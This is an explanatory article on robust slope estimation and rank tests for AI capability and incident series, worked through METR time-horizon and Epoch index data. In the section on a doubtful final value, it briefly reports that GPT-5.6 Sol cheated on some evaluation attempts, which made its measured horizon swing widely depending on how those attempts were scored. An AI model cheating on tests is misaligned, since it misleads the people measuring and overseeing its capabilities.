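# Estimating trends in AI benchmark and incident series: robust slopes, rank tests and non-linear growth

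## What the series measure and what a trend line claims

Trend estimation reduces a series of dated measurements to a rate, such as points per year on an index or a doubling time in months. In AI, the measurements are benchmark results for successive models or yearly counts of incidents. These series are short, noisy and often revised. The usual method is to fit a straight line by least squares. Two alternatives for noisy data are the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes of the lines through every pair of points, and the Mann–Kendall test, which uses only the order of the values to check whether a series rises or falls. What any of these methods can establish depends first on how the data were produced.

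### Four kinds of series

The simplest series is the percentage score on one benchmark, which is the share of a fixed set of test questions or tasks that a model gets right. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, is an example. The score cannot exceed 100%, and its floor is not always zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%. Scores near the floor or ceiling barely distinguish models of different ability, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between. A series on one benchmark is therefore usually too short to show a long-run trend.

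Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability for every model, and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark, all at once, to match the observed scores as closely as possible. On the curve in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with an index of 140 has an expected ARC-AGI score of 25%, rising to 48% at 145 and 72% at 150.

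The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to those two. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.5. Epoch AI cautions that a single value has no meaning on its own. Because the values are fitted jointly, a model's index can also change when new results come in for other models.

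METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance in human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human takes. First, METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Where it has no successful time, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. Then the model attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt pass or fail. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

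The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work unsupervised. The systems usually finish much faster than the humans did. The chance of success on tasks of that length is 50% on average, but it varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

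Incident counts come from reports rather than tests. The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, as Our World in Data (2026) defines them, and the yearly figure is the number of incidents on file for that year. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of Stanford's annual AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. The 2026 edition gives 362 for 2025. The count depends on what people report as well as on what happens, and the totals for past years keep changing as the database grows, as Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

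### Six models for worked examples

The small dataset below is enough to show how the estimators behave. The horizons and their intervals come from the table METR (2026) published in January, and the release dates come from Epoch's data. GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 are OpenAI models, and the three Claude models are Anthropic's. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes, so an increase of one unit means the horizon doubled.

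| Model | Release date | Days since GPT-4 | 50% time horizon (min) | 95% interval (min) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 101 | 58–170 | 6.66 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.74 |
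| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.32 |

Two features of the table matter later. Almost two years separate the first model from the second, and Claude Opus 4 scored below o3, which came out five weeks earlier.

The values are illustrative and are no longer METR's best estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting (a penalty term had made the S-curves too shallow), and the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's data file in October 2026, gives it as about 4.9 hours, or 294 minutes. In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks that take humans far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended,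 as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### From points to a slope

Exponential growth appears as an upward curve on an ordinary axis and as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The incident counts are an example. The 2024 figure and its growth rate imply about 149 incidents in 2023, so the series runs 149, 233, 362. The yearly increases are 84 and 129, so the ordinary plot bends upward. The yearly ratios are 1.56 and 1.55, so the three points lie almost exactly on a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

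That is why METR and others fit their lines to the logarithm of the time horizon. With base-2 logarithms, the slope of the line is the number of doublings a year. With natural logarithms, dividing the slope by 0.693 gives that number. The doubling time in days is 365 divided by the number of doublings a year. Epoch fits a line to the ECI itself and reports points a year, because the index has an arbitrary zero and a doubling time would be meaningless.

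The line is $y = a + bt$, where $t$ is the date, $y$ the value (here the log₂ horizon), $a$ the starting level and $b$ the slope. The vertical distance from a point to the line is its residual. Least squares picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible, which gives

$$b = \frac{\sum (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2},$$

with $\bar t$ and $\bar y$ the averages of the dates and the values. For the six models $b$ comes to 2.39 doublings a year, and 365 / 2.39 is a doubling time of 153 days. The largest residual belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On its release date the line stands at 83 minutes and the model managed 60, so it sits 0.47 doublings too low. Because of the squaring, a residual twice as large adds four times as much to the sum.

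A different set of six models would have given a different slope. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose range would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. The textbook formula, which uses the size of the residuals, gives an interval of 1.95 to 2.83 doublings a year here, or a doubling time of 129 to 187 days. METR calculates the intervals in the table by repeatedly redrawing tasks and attempts at random from its own results and refitting the curve, so those intervals instead show how much the estimates depend on which tasks happened to be in the suite. The textbook interval for the slope assumes that the six residuals are independent, which is doubtful because all six models faced the same tasks.

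A p-value is the probability of estimating a slope at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true slope were zero and the assumptions held. For the six models it is about 0.0001, which makes "no trend" very hard to defend but is not the probability that the trend is real. The rate can also be uncertain even when the p-value is this small. These same six points are compatible with a doubling every four months or every six.

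### Three claims in one line

Someone who draws a line through such a series and labels it "doubles every 153 days" is usually making three claims that need different evidence: that the series rises, that it rises at rate $b$, and that it will keep rising at that rate.

The order of the values is nearly enough to show that the series rises, provided the gaps between them are large compared with the measurement error. The time horizons easily meet this condition for models far apart in the series. GPT-4's interval ends at 6.9 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's begins at 170 minutes, so a 20% correction would not come close to closing the gap. But the intervals of neighbouring models can overlap, as those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 do over most of their length. In a note for METR, one of the original horizon paper's main authors admitted to having no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus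 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual estimates because the models' errors are correlated, but the same author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The rate is harder to establish, because it has to hold up when the analyst changes the time window and the measure. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time is 196.5 days when the fit includes all models since 2019, 130.8 days for models released since 2023, and 88.6 days for those released since 2024. These equal 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, or annual growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. All three are least-squares slopes on overlapping data, and there is little reason to treat any one of them as the rate without a justification for its window.

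The estimated growth rate also depends on the task suite. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the set of models also changed a little. The estimated horizon fell 35% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, which makes the trend line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its late end. Measured human times are scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for recent models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR acknowledges in its note that if those estimates are off in one direction, the apparent acceleration of 2025 could be off as well.

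Still, a slope can be more reliable than the points it is fitted to. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis but leaves the slope $b$ unchanged. Even an uneven error may have little effect on the slope over a long enough range. Suppose the correction of March 2026 had taken 20% off all five models of 2025 and nothing off GPT-4. The doubling time of the six-model line would go from 153 days to 161, well inside its confidence interval. This is roughly the METR author's defence of the original paper, which emphasised the long-run slope over any single model's horizon. But it does not establish what a constant slope means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor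 of ten.

The fit cannot establish the third claim, that the rate will continue. Epoch's trend data mark every date after 9 June 2026, the last record-setting release in the fit, as beyond the fitted range. They also give one interval for the rate and a separate, wider prediction interval for the score of the next record-setting model. For 1 January 2027 the line gives an ECI of about 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Even this wider interval assumes that the straight line still applies on that date.

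One kind of evidence about whether a trend will continue is a record of forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits candidate curves to the earlier part of a series and scores them on the later part. The six-model line allows a crude version of this test. Extended by ten weeks to 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it predicts a horizon of 6.7 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6. The prediction was almost half below that estimate, but close to the model's horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks alone. The comparison is also rough because it mixes values from before and after the March correction. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so those tasks could not have confirmed a trend that continued past that point.

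The other kind of evidence concerns causes. In November 2026 METR published a study of research inside Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two findings from it that are easy to confuse. The first is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The second is that METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further progress and saw no evidence of significant ones. Only the second finding is about the future, and it is much weaker than the first because it is a failure to find obstacles, has no interval and covers one company.

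A trend can also continue on its own series and mislead about another. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has happened with METR's chart. By his account, the length of real internal research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating the chart would suggest. If he is right, METR's line may still fit METR's tasks. The error would be in generalizing from those tasks to research work as a whole, and a better slope estimator would not fix it.

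## The Theil–Sen slope and what its robustness protects against

The Theil–Sen slope can help when a few values in an otherwise sound series are badly wrong. *Estimates of the Regression Coefficient Based on Kendall's Tau* (Sen, 1968) describes least squares as "vulnerable to gross errors", whereas the Theil–Sen slope limits how far any one value can move the result. But that limit is loose on series as short as most AI series, and the estimator gives little protection against errors that many models share.

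### Computing the slope

Theil (1950), in *A rank-invariant method of linear and polynomial regression analysis I and II*, took the slope of the line through every pair of points and built a confidence interval from the sorted list. Later that year, in *A rank-invariant method of linear and polynomial regression analysis III* (1950), he suggested the median of the list as an estimate. Sen extended the method to data in which several points share a date, by leaving out the pairs with no time between them. The estimate is

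$$\hat b = \operatorname*{median}_{i<j,\; t_i \neq t_j} \; \frac{y_j - y_i}{t_j - t_i}.$$

With $n$ points on different dates there are $n(n-1)/2$ slopes, so the six models give 15. In doublings a year, they are:

| From \ to | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.10 | 2.44 | 2.21 | 2.47 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 7.24 | 3.15 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
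| o3 | | | −2.64 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | | | | 5.13 | 3.26 |
| GPT-5 | | | | | 1.94 |

The median is the eighth value in ascending order, 2.47 doublings a year, which is the slope from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This gives a doubling time of 148 days, compared with 153 days for least squares.

The most extreme slopes come from pairs of models released close together, because dividing by a short gap magnifies any error in the horizons. o3 came out 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had twice its horizon, which gives a slope of 7.24. Claude Opus 4 came out 36 days after o3 and had a shorter horizon, which gives a slope of −2.64. The five slopes that start at GPT-4 cover gaps of about two years or more, and all lie between 2.10 and 2.47.

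The least-squares slope is also an average of these 15 slopes, with each one weighted by the square of the time between its two models. The five GPT-4 slopes have 94% of the total weight. The Theil–Sen calculation weights all 15 slopes equally, regardless of the time between models, so the GPT-4 slopes have only a third of the weight.

An analyst also needs an intercept to draw a line or make a forecast, and two formulas are common. MathWorld's *Theil-Sen Estimator* gives the median of $y_i - \hat b t_i$ over all points. *Nonparametric Estimate of Trend*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, subtracts the slope times the median date from the median value. These formulas put the line at 3.2 and 2.8 minutes, respectively, on GPT-4's release date. Two programs that report the same Theil–Sen slope can therefore give forecasts that differ by 15%.

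### How precise the median is

Theil's confidence interval uses only the order of the errors. Suppose the true slope is $b$. Subtracting $bt$ from each value removes the trend and leaves six remainders. If the errors are independent and come from one distribution, all 720 orderings of these remainders are equally likely. A pair whose later model has the lower remainder is exactly a pair whose slope is below $b$. Only 20 of the 720 orderings have two or fewer such pairs, so the chance that $b$ lies below the third-smallest slope is 20/720, or 2.8%. The same holds at the top of the list. The range from the 3rd to the 13th slope is therefore a 94.4% confidence interval. (Counting pairs in this way is also the basis of the Mann–Kendall test.)

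For the six models, the Theil–Sen interval is 2.10 to 4.08 doublings a year, which is a doubling time of 89 to 174 days. The textbook least-squares interval was 129 to 187 days. The Theil–Sen interval extends to much faster growth because the steep, noisy slopes between the 2025 models fill the upper part of its ranked list of pairwise slopes. Theil notes that the method needs at least five points to reach the 5% level.

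The assumption of a single error distribution is doubtful here, since METR's intervals are wider for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 than for o3. Theil offers a variant that allows the spread to differ between points, provided the errors are symmetric. It pairs each point in the early half of the series with its counterpart in the late half. The six models give only three slopes (2.21, 4.08 and 2.31), and even the interval from the lowest to the highest has only 75% confidence. Theil gives 12 points as the minimum for 95% confidence.

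The usual measure of what robustness costs is efficiency, the variance of the least-squares slope divided by the variance of the robust one. Peng, Wang and Wang (2007), in *Consistency and Asymptotic Distribution of the Theil-Sen Estimator*, derived the large-sample variance after finding a gap in Sen's proof. For points on different dates it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b) \approx \frac{n^3}{9\,D_n^2\,B^2}, \qquad D_n = \sum_i \sum_j |t_i - t_j|, \qquad B = \int f(u)^2\,du,$$

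where $f$ is the density of the errors. For normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, $B = 1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$. If the dates are one unit apart, $D_n$ is about $n^3/3$ and the variance comes to $4\pi\sigma^2/n^3$. The least-squares variance is $12\sigma^2/n^3$. The ratio is $3/\pi$, or 95.5%, so Theil–Sen loses very little even when the errors suit least squares perfectly. With double-exponential errors, which have heavier tails, the same formula gives 150%, and Theil–Sen is the more precise of the two.

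The often-quoted efficiency of 95.5% requires evenly spaced dates. For uneven dates, the efficiency is $3/\pi$ times the squared correlation between the dates and their ranks. That squared correlation is 0.69 for the six models, because the two-year gap after GPT-4 counts as a single step in rank, so the efficiency falls to about 66%. This large-sample formula is only a rough guide for six points, but it suggests that the robust slope is noticeably noisier on data like these.

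### How many bad values it tolerates

The breakdown point is the largest share of bad data that an estimator tolerates before it can be pushed to any value. For least squares it is zero, since one sufficiently wrong value can produce any slope. For Theil–Sen, suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the points is bad. In a large sample, pairs of two good points make up $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ of all pairs. The median stays among the good slopes as long as they are the majority:

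$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 > \tfrac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon < 1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.293.$$

The practical tolerance is lower in a short series because the number of bad values has to be a whole number. With six models, one bad value affects 5 of the 15 slopes, so most slopes are still good. Two bad values affect 9, which can shift the median by any amount if the two latest models are both far too high. Seven models still tolerate only one bad value, while eight tolerate two.

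Theil–Sen best handles an isolated error in the middle of the series. Suppose someone enters o3's horizon as 121 hours instead of 121 minutes. The slopes from earlier models to o3 become very large and the slopes from o3 to later ones become very negative, but the median slope stays at exactly 2.47. The least-squares slope rises from 2.39 to 2.65. That is a modest change for a 60-fold error, because o3's date is close to the average date and its value therefore has little effect on the slope.

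Siegel proposed a more resistant version, repeated medians, in 1982. For each point, it takes the median of the slopes to all the other points, then the median of those medians. A bad point can distort its own median, but a good point's median stays reliable as long as fewer than half of its slopes lead to bad points. The breakdown point is therefore 50%. For the six models, the result is 2.55 doublings a year, or one doubling every 143 days.

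Climate researchers use Theil–Sen routinely. *On Changes of Global Wet-bulb Temperature and Snowfall Regimes* (Tamang, Ebtehaj and colleagues, 2019) uses it for temperature trends because it needs no assumption about the error distribution and resists outliers better than least squares. The paper's series covers the 39 years from 1979 to 2017, which gives 741 pairwise slopes, and their median would stay bounded even if 11 of the yearly values were arbitrarily wrong. No published trend in AI capabilities seems to use the method. METR and Epoch AI fit theirs by least squares, and with only a handful of unevenly spaced models, switching to Theil–Sen would protect against outliers much less than it does in climatology.

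### A doubtful value at the end

The newest model in a series is often the hardest to measure, and it also sits where an error does most to tilt the line. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released on 26 June 2026, is an extreme case. METR put its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Adding the model to the other six gives these slopes in doublings a year:

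| Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Theil–Sen | Repeated medians | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model left out | 2.47 | 2.55 | 2.39 |
| 11.3 hours | 2.44 | 2.37 | 2.36 |
| 71 hours | 3.15 | 3.21 | 2.87 |
| 270 hours | 3.23 | 3.21 | 3.23 |
| 2,700 hours (hypothetical) | 3.23 | 3.21 | 3.86 |

Raising the one doubtful value among the seven from 11.3 to 71 hours increases the Theil–Sen slope by 0.71 doublings per year and the least-squares slope by only 0.50, even though one value in seven is well below the Theil–Sen breakdown point. The Theil–Sen doubling time falls from 149 days to 116, and the least-squares doubling time from 155 to 127. Repeated medians do no better, despite their 50% breakdown point.

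GPT-5.6 Sol adds six slopes to the original 15, so the median becomes the 11th of 21. At 11.3 hours, four of the new slopes fall below the median and two above it. At 71 hours, all six are above it, so the median moves up the list and crosses a gap in the original slopes between 2.66 and 3.15. In a series with hundreds of slopes, neighbouring values would be close together, and the same move up the list would change the median only slightly.

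The breakdown point does guarantee that the influence has a limit. Once the model's horizon exceeds about 92 hours, all six new slopes are above 3.23 and the Theil–Sen estimate stops changing. Whatever the horizon is, the estimate lies between 2.31 and 3.23 doublings a year, a doubling time of 113 to 158 days. Least squares has no such limit, and each further doubling of the horizon adds 0.19 doublings a year to its slope.

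Least squares cannot use "more than 270 hours" without an arbitrary choice of value, but Theil–Sen gives a slope of 3.23 for any value above 270 hours. Under either method, the slope still depends heavily on whether 11.3 hours or one of the higher figures is used, which is a judgement about what should count as success. Publishing the slope for each scoring rule is more informative than reporting a single slope from a robust estimator.

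### A lone value at the start

GPT-4 is in the opposite position, with almost two years between it and the next model. It is a high-leverage point, meaning that its value can strongly affect the fitted line. If that value changes, the least-squares line at that date moves by 94% of the change. The line therefore passes close to GPT-4 almost regardless of its value, so a small residual there is not evidence that the measurement is accurate.

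Moving GPT-4 from the bottom of METR's interval to the top, with everything else fixed, lowers the least-squares slope from 2.85 to 1.99 and the Theil–Sen slope from 2.94 to 2.31. The Theil–Sen slope changes somewhat less, and raising GPT-4's value even further would not lower it below 2.31.

Both the Theil–Sen and least-squares slopes depend on whether GPT-4 is included. Without it, they are 3.19 and 3.10 respectively, so both doubling times fall below 120 days. The five remaining models cover only nine months, so more data would help more than a different estimator. METR has also measured models from the gap after GPT-4, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and o1, and a serious estimate would use them.

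### Errors that many models share

The breakdown point is the share of bad values an estimator can tolerate, and the examples so far had only one bad value. But every METR horizon depends on the same tasks, estimates of human working time and type of success curve. A mistake in any of these can shift many horizons in the same direction, which may affect most of the pairwise slopes.

METR's analysis of March 2026 gives an idea of how large such errors are. Besides the penalty term that METR corrected that month, it examined these sources:

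| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | All models |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Recent models, especially Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower; anything from 0 to 60% is possible | Claude Opus 4.5 and later |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Recent models |

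The curve matters because METR's standard S-curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better.

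The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the models that can do them. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that without the noise, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be 25–40% lower and those of models before Claude Opus 4.5 would not change substantially. METR has little confidence in the exact figures, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

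A shared error can move the Theil–Sen slope more than the least-squares slope. Suppose a different curve lowered the estimates for two of the six models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by 35% each. This is a severe case, since METR found smaller effects for most models than for Claude Opus 4.6. The Theil–Sen slope would fall from 2.47 to 2.19 and the least-squares slope from 2.39 to 2.22. The Theil–Sen slope falls further because 9 of the 15 pairwise slopes involve at least one of the two models.

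If the same correction applied to all five 2025 models, Theil–Sen would do better, falling to 2.31 against 2.14 for least squares. But lowering those five horizons has exactly the same effect on the slope as raising GPT-4's alone, so no calculation on the six horizons could distinguish an error shared by the five from an error in GPT-4's.

Confidence intervals do not settle this either. METR resamples its tasks separately for each model, so the published intervals do not show how strongly the errors in two models' horizon estimates are correlated. Theil's interval for the slope, like the textbook one, assumes that these errors are independent.

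The remedy is to change the shared assumption and refit every model. METR did this with about ten alternative curves and tested each on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A version of the standard curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best. Most alternatives lowered the recent 50% horizons, though the new estimates generally stayed within the published intervals. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than these modelling choices. Testing that properly requires a different set of tasks.

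### When the outlier is real

Robust methods work best when extreme values are mistakes, but in AI data an extreme value can also be the first sign of a real advance.

This question came up with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 40% lower on METR's private tasks alone than on the full suite. For most models, the two differed by 5–10%. METR traced almost all of the gap to RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks that involve optimising machine-learning systems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its attempts on four of them, compared with 0–50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model also did well on similar optimisation work elsewhere. METR concluded that the gains were probably legitimate and that they showed how much a few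 tasks can change a horizon.

Adding this model to the original six gives a Theil–Sen slope of 3.15 with the full-suite horizon and 2.44 with the private-task horizon. The least-squares slopes are 2.53 and 2.41. These fits again mix horizons from before and after METR's correction. The jump changes the robust slope a lot because the series is so short. In a long series, a single model would hardly change it, and an analyst might dismiss a genuine advance as noise. In both cases the response depends on where the new slopes fall in the sorted list, not on whether the advance is real.

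METR reached its conclusion by examining individual tasks and asking the developer about training data. Later models provide another way to tell a real advance from a measurement accident, since only a real advance should persist in them. Until such evidence exists, the sensible course is to keep the model in the series and publish the slope with and without it.

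## The Mann–Kendall test and series made of records

The Mann–Kendall test uses only the order of the values, so an error affects the result only if it changes that order. The slope depends heavily on whether GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270, but the test result is the same either way, because both figures are above all six earlier horizons.

### Counting rising and falling pairs

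Each pair of values scores +1 if the later value is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two are equal. The test statistic is the sum:

$$S = \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sgn}(y_j - y_i).$$

These are the signs of the pairwise slopes behind the Theil–Sen estimate. For the six models, 14 of the 15 slopes are positive and the one from o3 to Claude Opus 4 is negative, so $S$ is 13. Kendall's tau is $S$ divided by the number of pairs, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 13/15, or 0.87.

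The null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from one distribution, which makes all 720 orderings equally likely, as in Theil's interval. One ordering gives $S = 15$, and five give 13 because a perfectly rising series has five pairs of neighbours that can be swapped. Another six orderings give −13 or −15, so the exact two-sided p-value is 12/720, or 0.017.

Counting orderings becomes laborious in long series, so analysts usually rely on a normal approximation. Under the same hypothesis $S$ has mean zero and variance

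$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \frac{n(n-1)(2n+5) - \sum_m t_m(t_m-1)(2t_m+5)}{18},$$

where $t_m$ is the number of values in the $m$-th group of equal values. Without ties the sum disappears. The standardised statistic is $Z = (S-1)/\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(S)}$ for positive $S$, with $S+1$ on top for negative $S$. For the six models the variance is 28.3 and $Z$ is 2.25, which gives a p-value of 0.024. Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, give eight values as the minimum for this approximation, so the exact figure is the better one here.

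Ties are common on benchmarks where several models reach the maximum score. If o3 and Claude Opus 4 had both scored 110 minutes, their pair would count as zero, $S$ would be 14 and the variance would fall to 27.3.

A perfectly ordered series of $n$ points gives the smallest possible p-value, $2/n!$. That is 0.33 for three points, 0.083 for four, 0.017 for five and 0.003 for six. So four points cannot be significant at the 5% level, however steeply they rise, and neither can the three yearly incident totals for 2023 to 2025. Without GPT-4, the other five models have one pair out of order and a p-value of 10/120, or 0.083, although their horizons rise from 60 to 320 minutes.

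The least-squares p-value for the six models was about 0.0001. The rank test gives a much weaker result because it ignores the large gap between GPT-4 and the rest. It also gives pairs with nearly equal estimates the same weight as any other pair. If the true order of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were reversed, $S$ would be 11 and the p-value 40/720, or 0.056. Significance at the 5% level therefore depends on a pair that METR's data cannot order with confidence.

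A gross error can also change the test's result. Entering o3's horizon as 121 hours left the Theil–Sen slope unchanged, but it puts o3 above all three later models, so $S$ falls to 9 and the p-value rises to 0.14. By contrast, adding GPT-5.6 Sol at any of its three horizons gives $S = 19$ out of 21 and a p-value of 0.003.

### A direction without a size or a shape

A small p-value is evidence that later values tend to be higher (or lower) than earlier ones. Fuwape and Ogunjo (2018), in *Modeling of raining season onset and cessation of tropical rainfall*, note that the test gives the direction of a trend but not its magnitude. A larger $Z$ does not mean faster growth, either. Coccia and Roshani (2022), in *New technological trajectories and research directions in Cloud Computing Technology, 2004-2021*, tested yearly counts of papers on topics within cloud computing. "Artificial intelligence"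 had a $Z$ of 5.33 and a Theil–Sen slope of about 20 papers a year, while "Internet of Things" had a slightly lower $Z$, 5.14, and a slope of 174. Without a correction for serial correlation, the maximum $Z$ for 18 distinct yearly values is 5.76, so any topic that grows almost every year has a $Z$ near that maximum.

The shape of the rise is just as invisible. These three series have very different futures, but the test treats them identically:

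| Shape | Six successive values | S | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | 15 | 0.003 |
| Accelerating | 100, 102, 106, 114, 128, 150 | 15 | 0.003 |
| Saturating | 100, 122, 136, 144, 148, 150 | 15 | 0.003 |

Taking logarithms would not change $S$ either, since it preserves the order.

The test can find a significant rise even when the series has started to fall. If ten successive models score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5, the last three scores fall steadily, but $S$ is still 27 out of a possible 45 and the p-value is about 0.02. *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* (Romano and Tirlea, 2024) proposes a local version of the statistic that compares only values within a chosen number of steps of each other. This version suits questions about short-term direction better, though it leaves even fewer pairs to compare in a short series.

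To test for acceleration, an analyst has to apply the test to the growth rates between successive releases. For the six models, these rates are 2.10, 7.24, −2.64, 5.13 and 1.94 doublings a year. Four of the ten pairs of rates rise and six fall, so $S$ is −2 and the p-value is 0.82. The test finds no evidence of acceleration, but it had little chance of detecting any. Adjacent rates share a model, so an overestimate of o3's horizon raises the rate before it and lowers the rate after it. This makes neighbouring rates negatively correlated, which reduces the chance of detecting a trend in them. Using a separate pair of models for each rate would avoid the overlap, but five rates would then require ten models, and the rates over short gaps would still be noisier than the others.

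A large p-value is not evidence that a series is flat. Fuwape and Ogunjo estimated that the rainy season at Ikom in Nigeria started 0.56 days later each year, or about 19 days later over their 34 years of data. This trend was not significant under the Mann–Kendall test.

### When neighbouring values are related

The exact p-value is valid only if the values are independent. Serial correlation, the dependence between observations close in time, violates this condition. If high values tend to follow high values, a series with no trend can drift up or down for a long stretch, and the test often gives a false positive.

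Yue and colleagues measured this in simulations. They generated trend-free series in which each value's deviation from the mean was a fraction $\rho$ of the previous deviation plus independent noise. They varied $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 and the length from 20 to 150 values, with 1,000 series for each setting. At $\rho = 0$ the test wrongly detected a trend in about 5% of series, as it should. The rate rose steadily with $\rho$ but barely changed with length.

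*Re-evaluation of the Power of the Mann-Kendall Test for Detecting Monotonic Trends* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) reports similar simulations with series of 50 and 100 values. The false positive rate was about 15% at $\rho = 0.3$. At $\rho = 0.9$ and 100 values, $Z$ had a variance of 13.2 instead of 1, but its mean was still zero and its distribution roughly normal. That variance implies false positives in about 59% of trendless series.

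Romano and Tirlea proved that a longer series does not solve the problem. For a large class of trendless series with serial correlation, the variance of $\sqrt n$ times Kendall's tau approaches

$$\frac49\left(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1} r_k\right),$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation between the ranks of values $k$ steps apart. The ordinary test assumes 4/9, whatever the length. For normally distributed data with $\rho = 0.3$, the expression in brackets is 1.82, which implies 14.6% false positives. This agrees closely with the simulations by Wang and colleagues.

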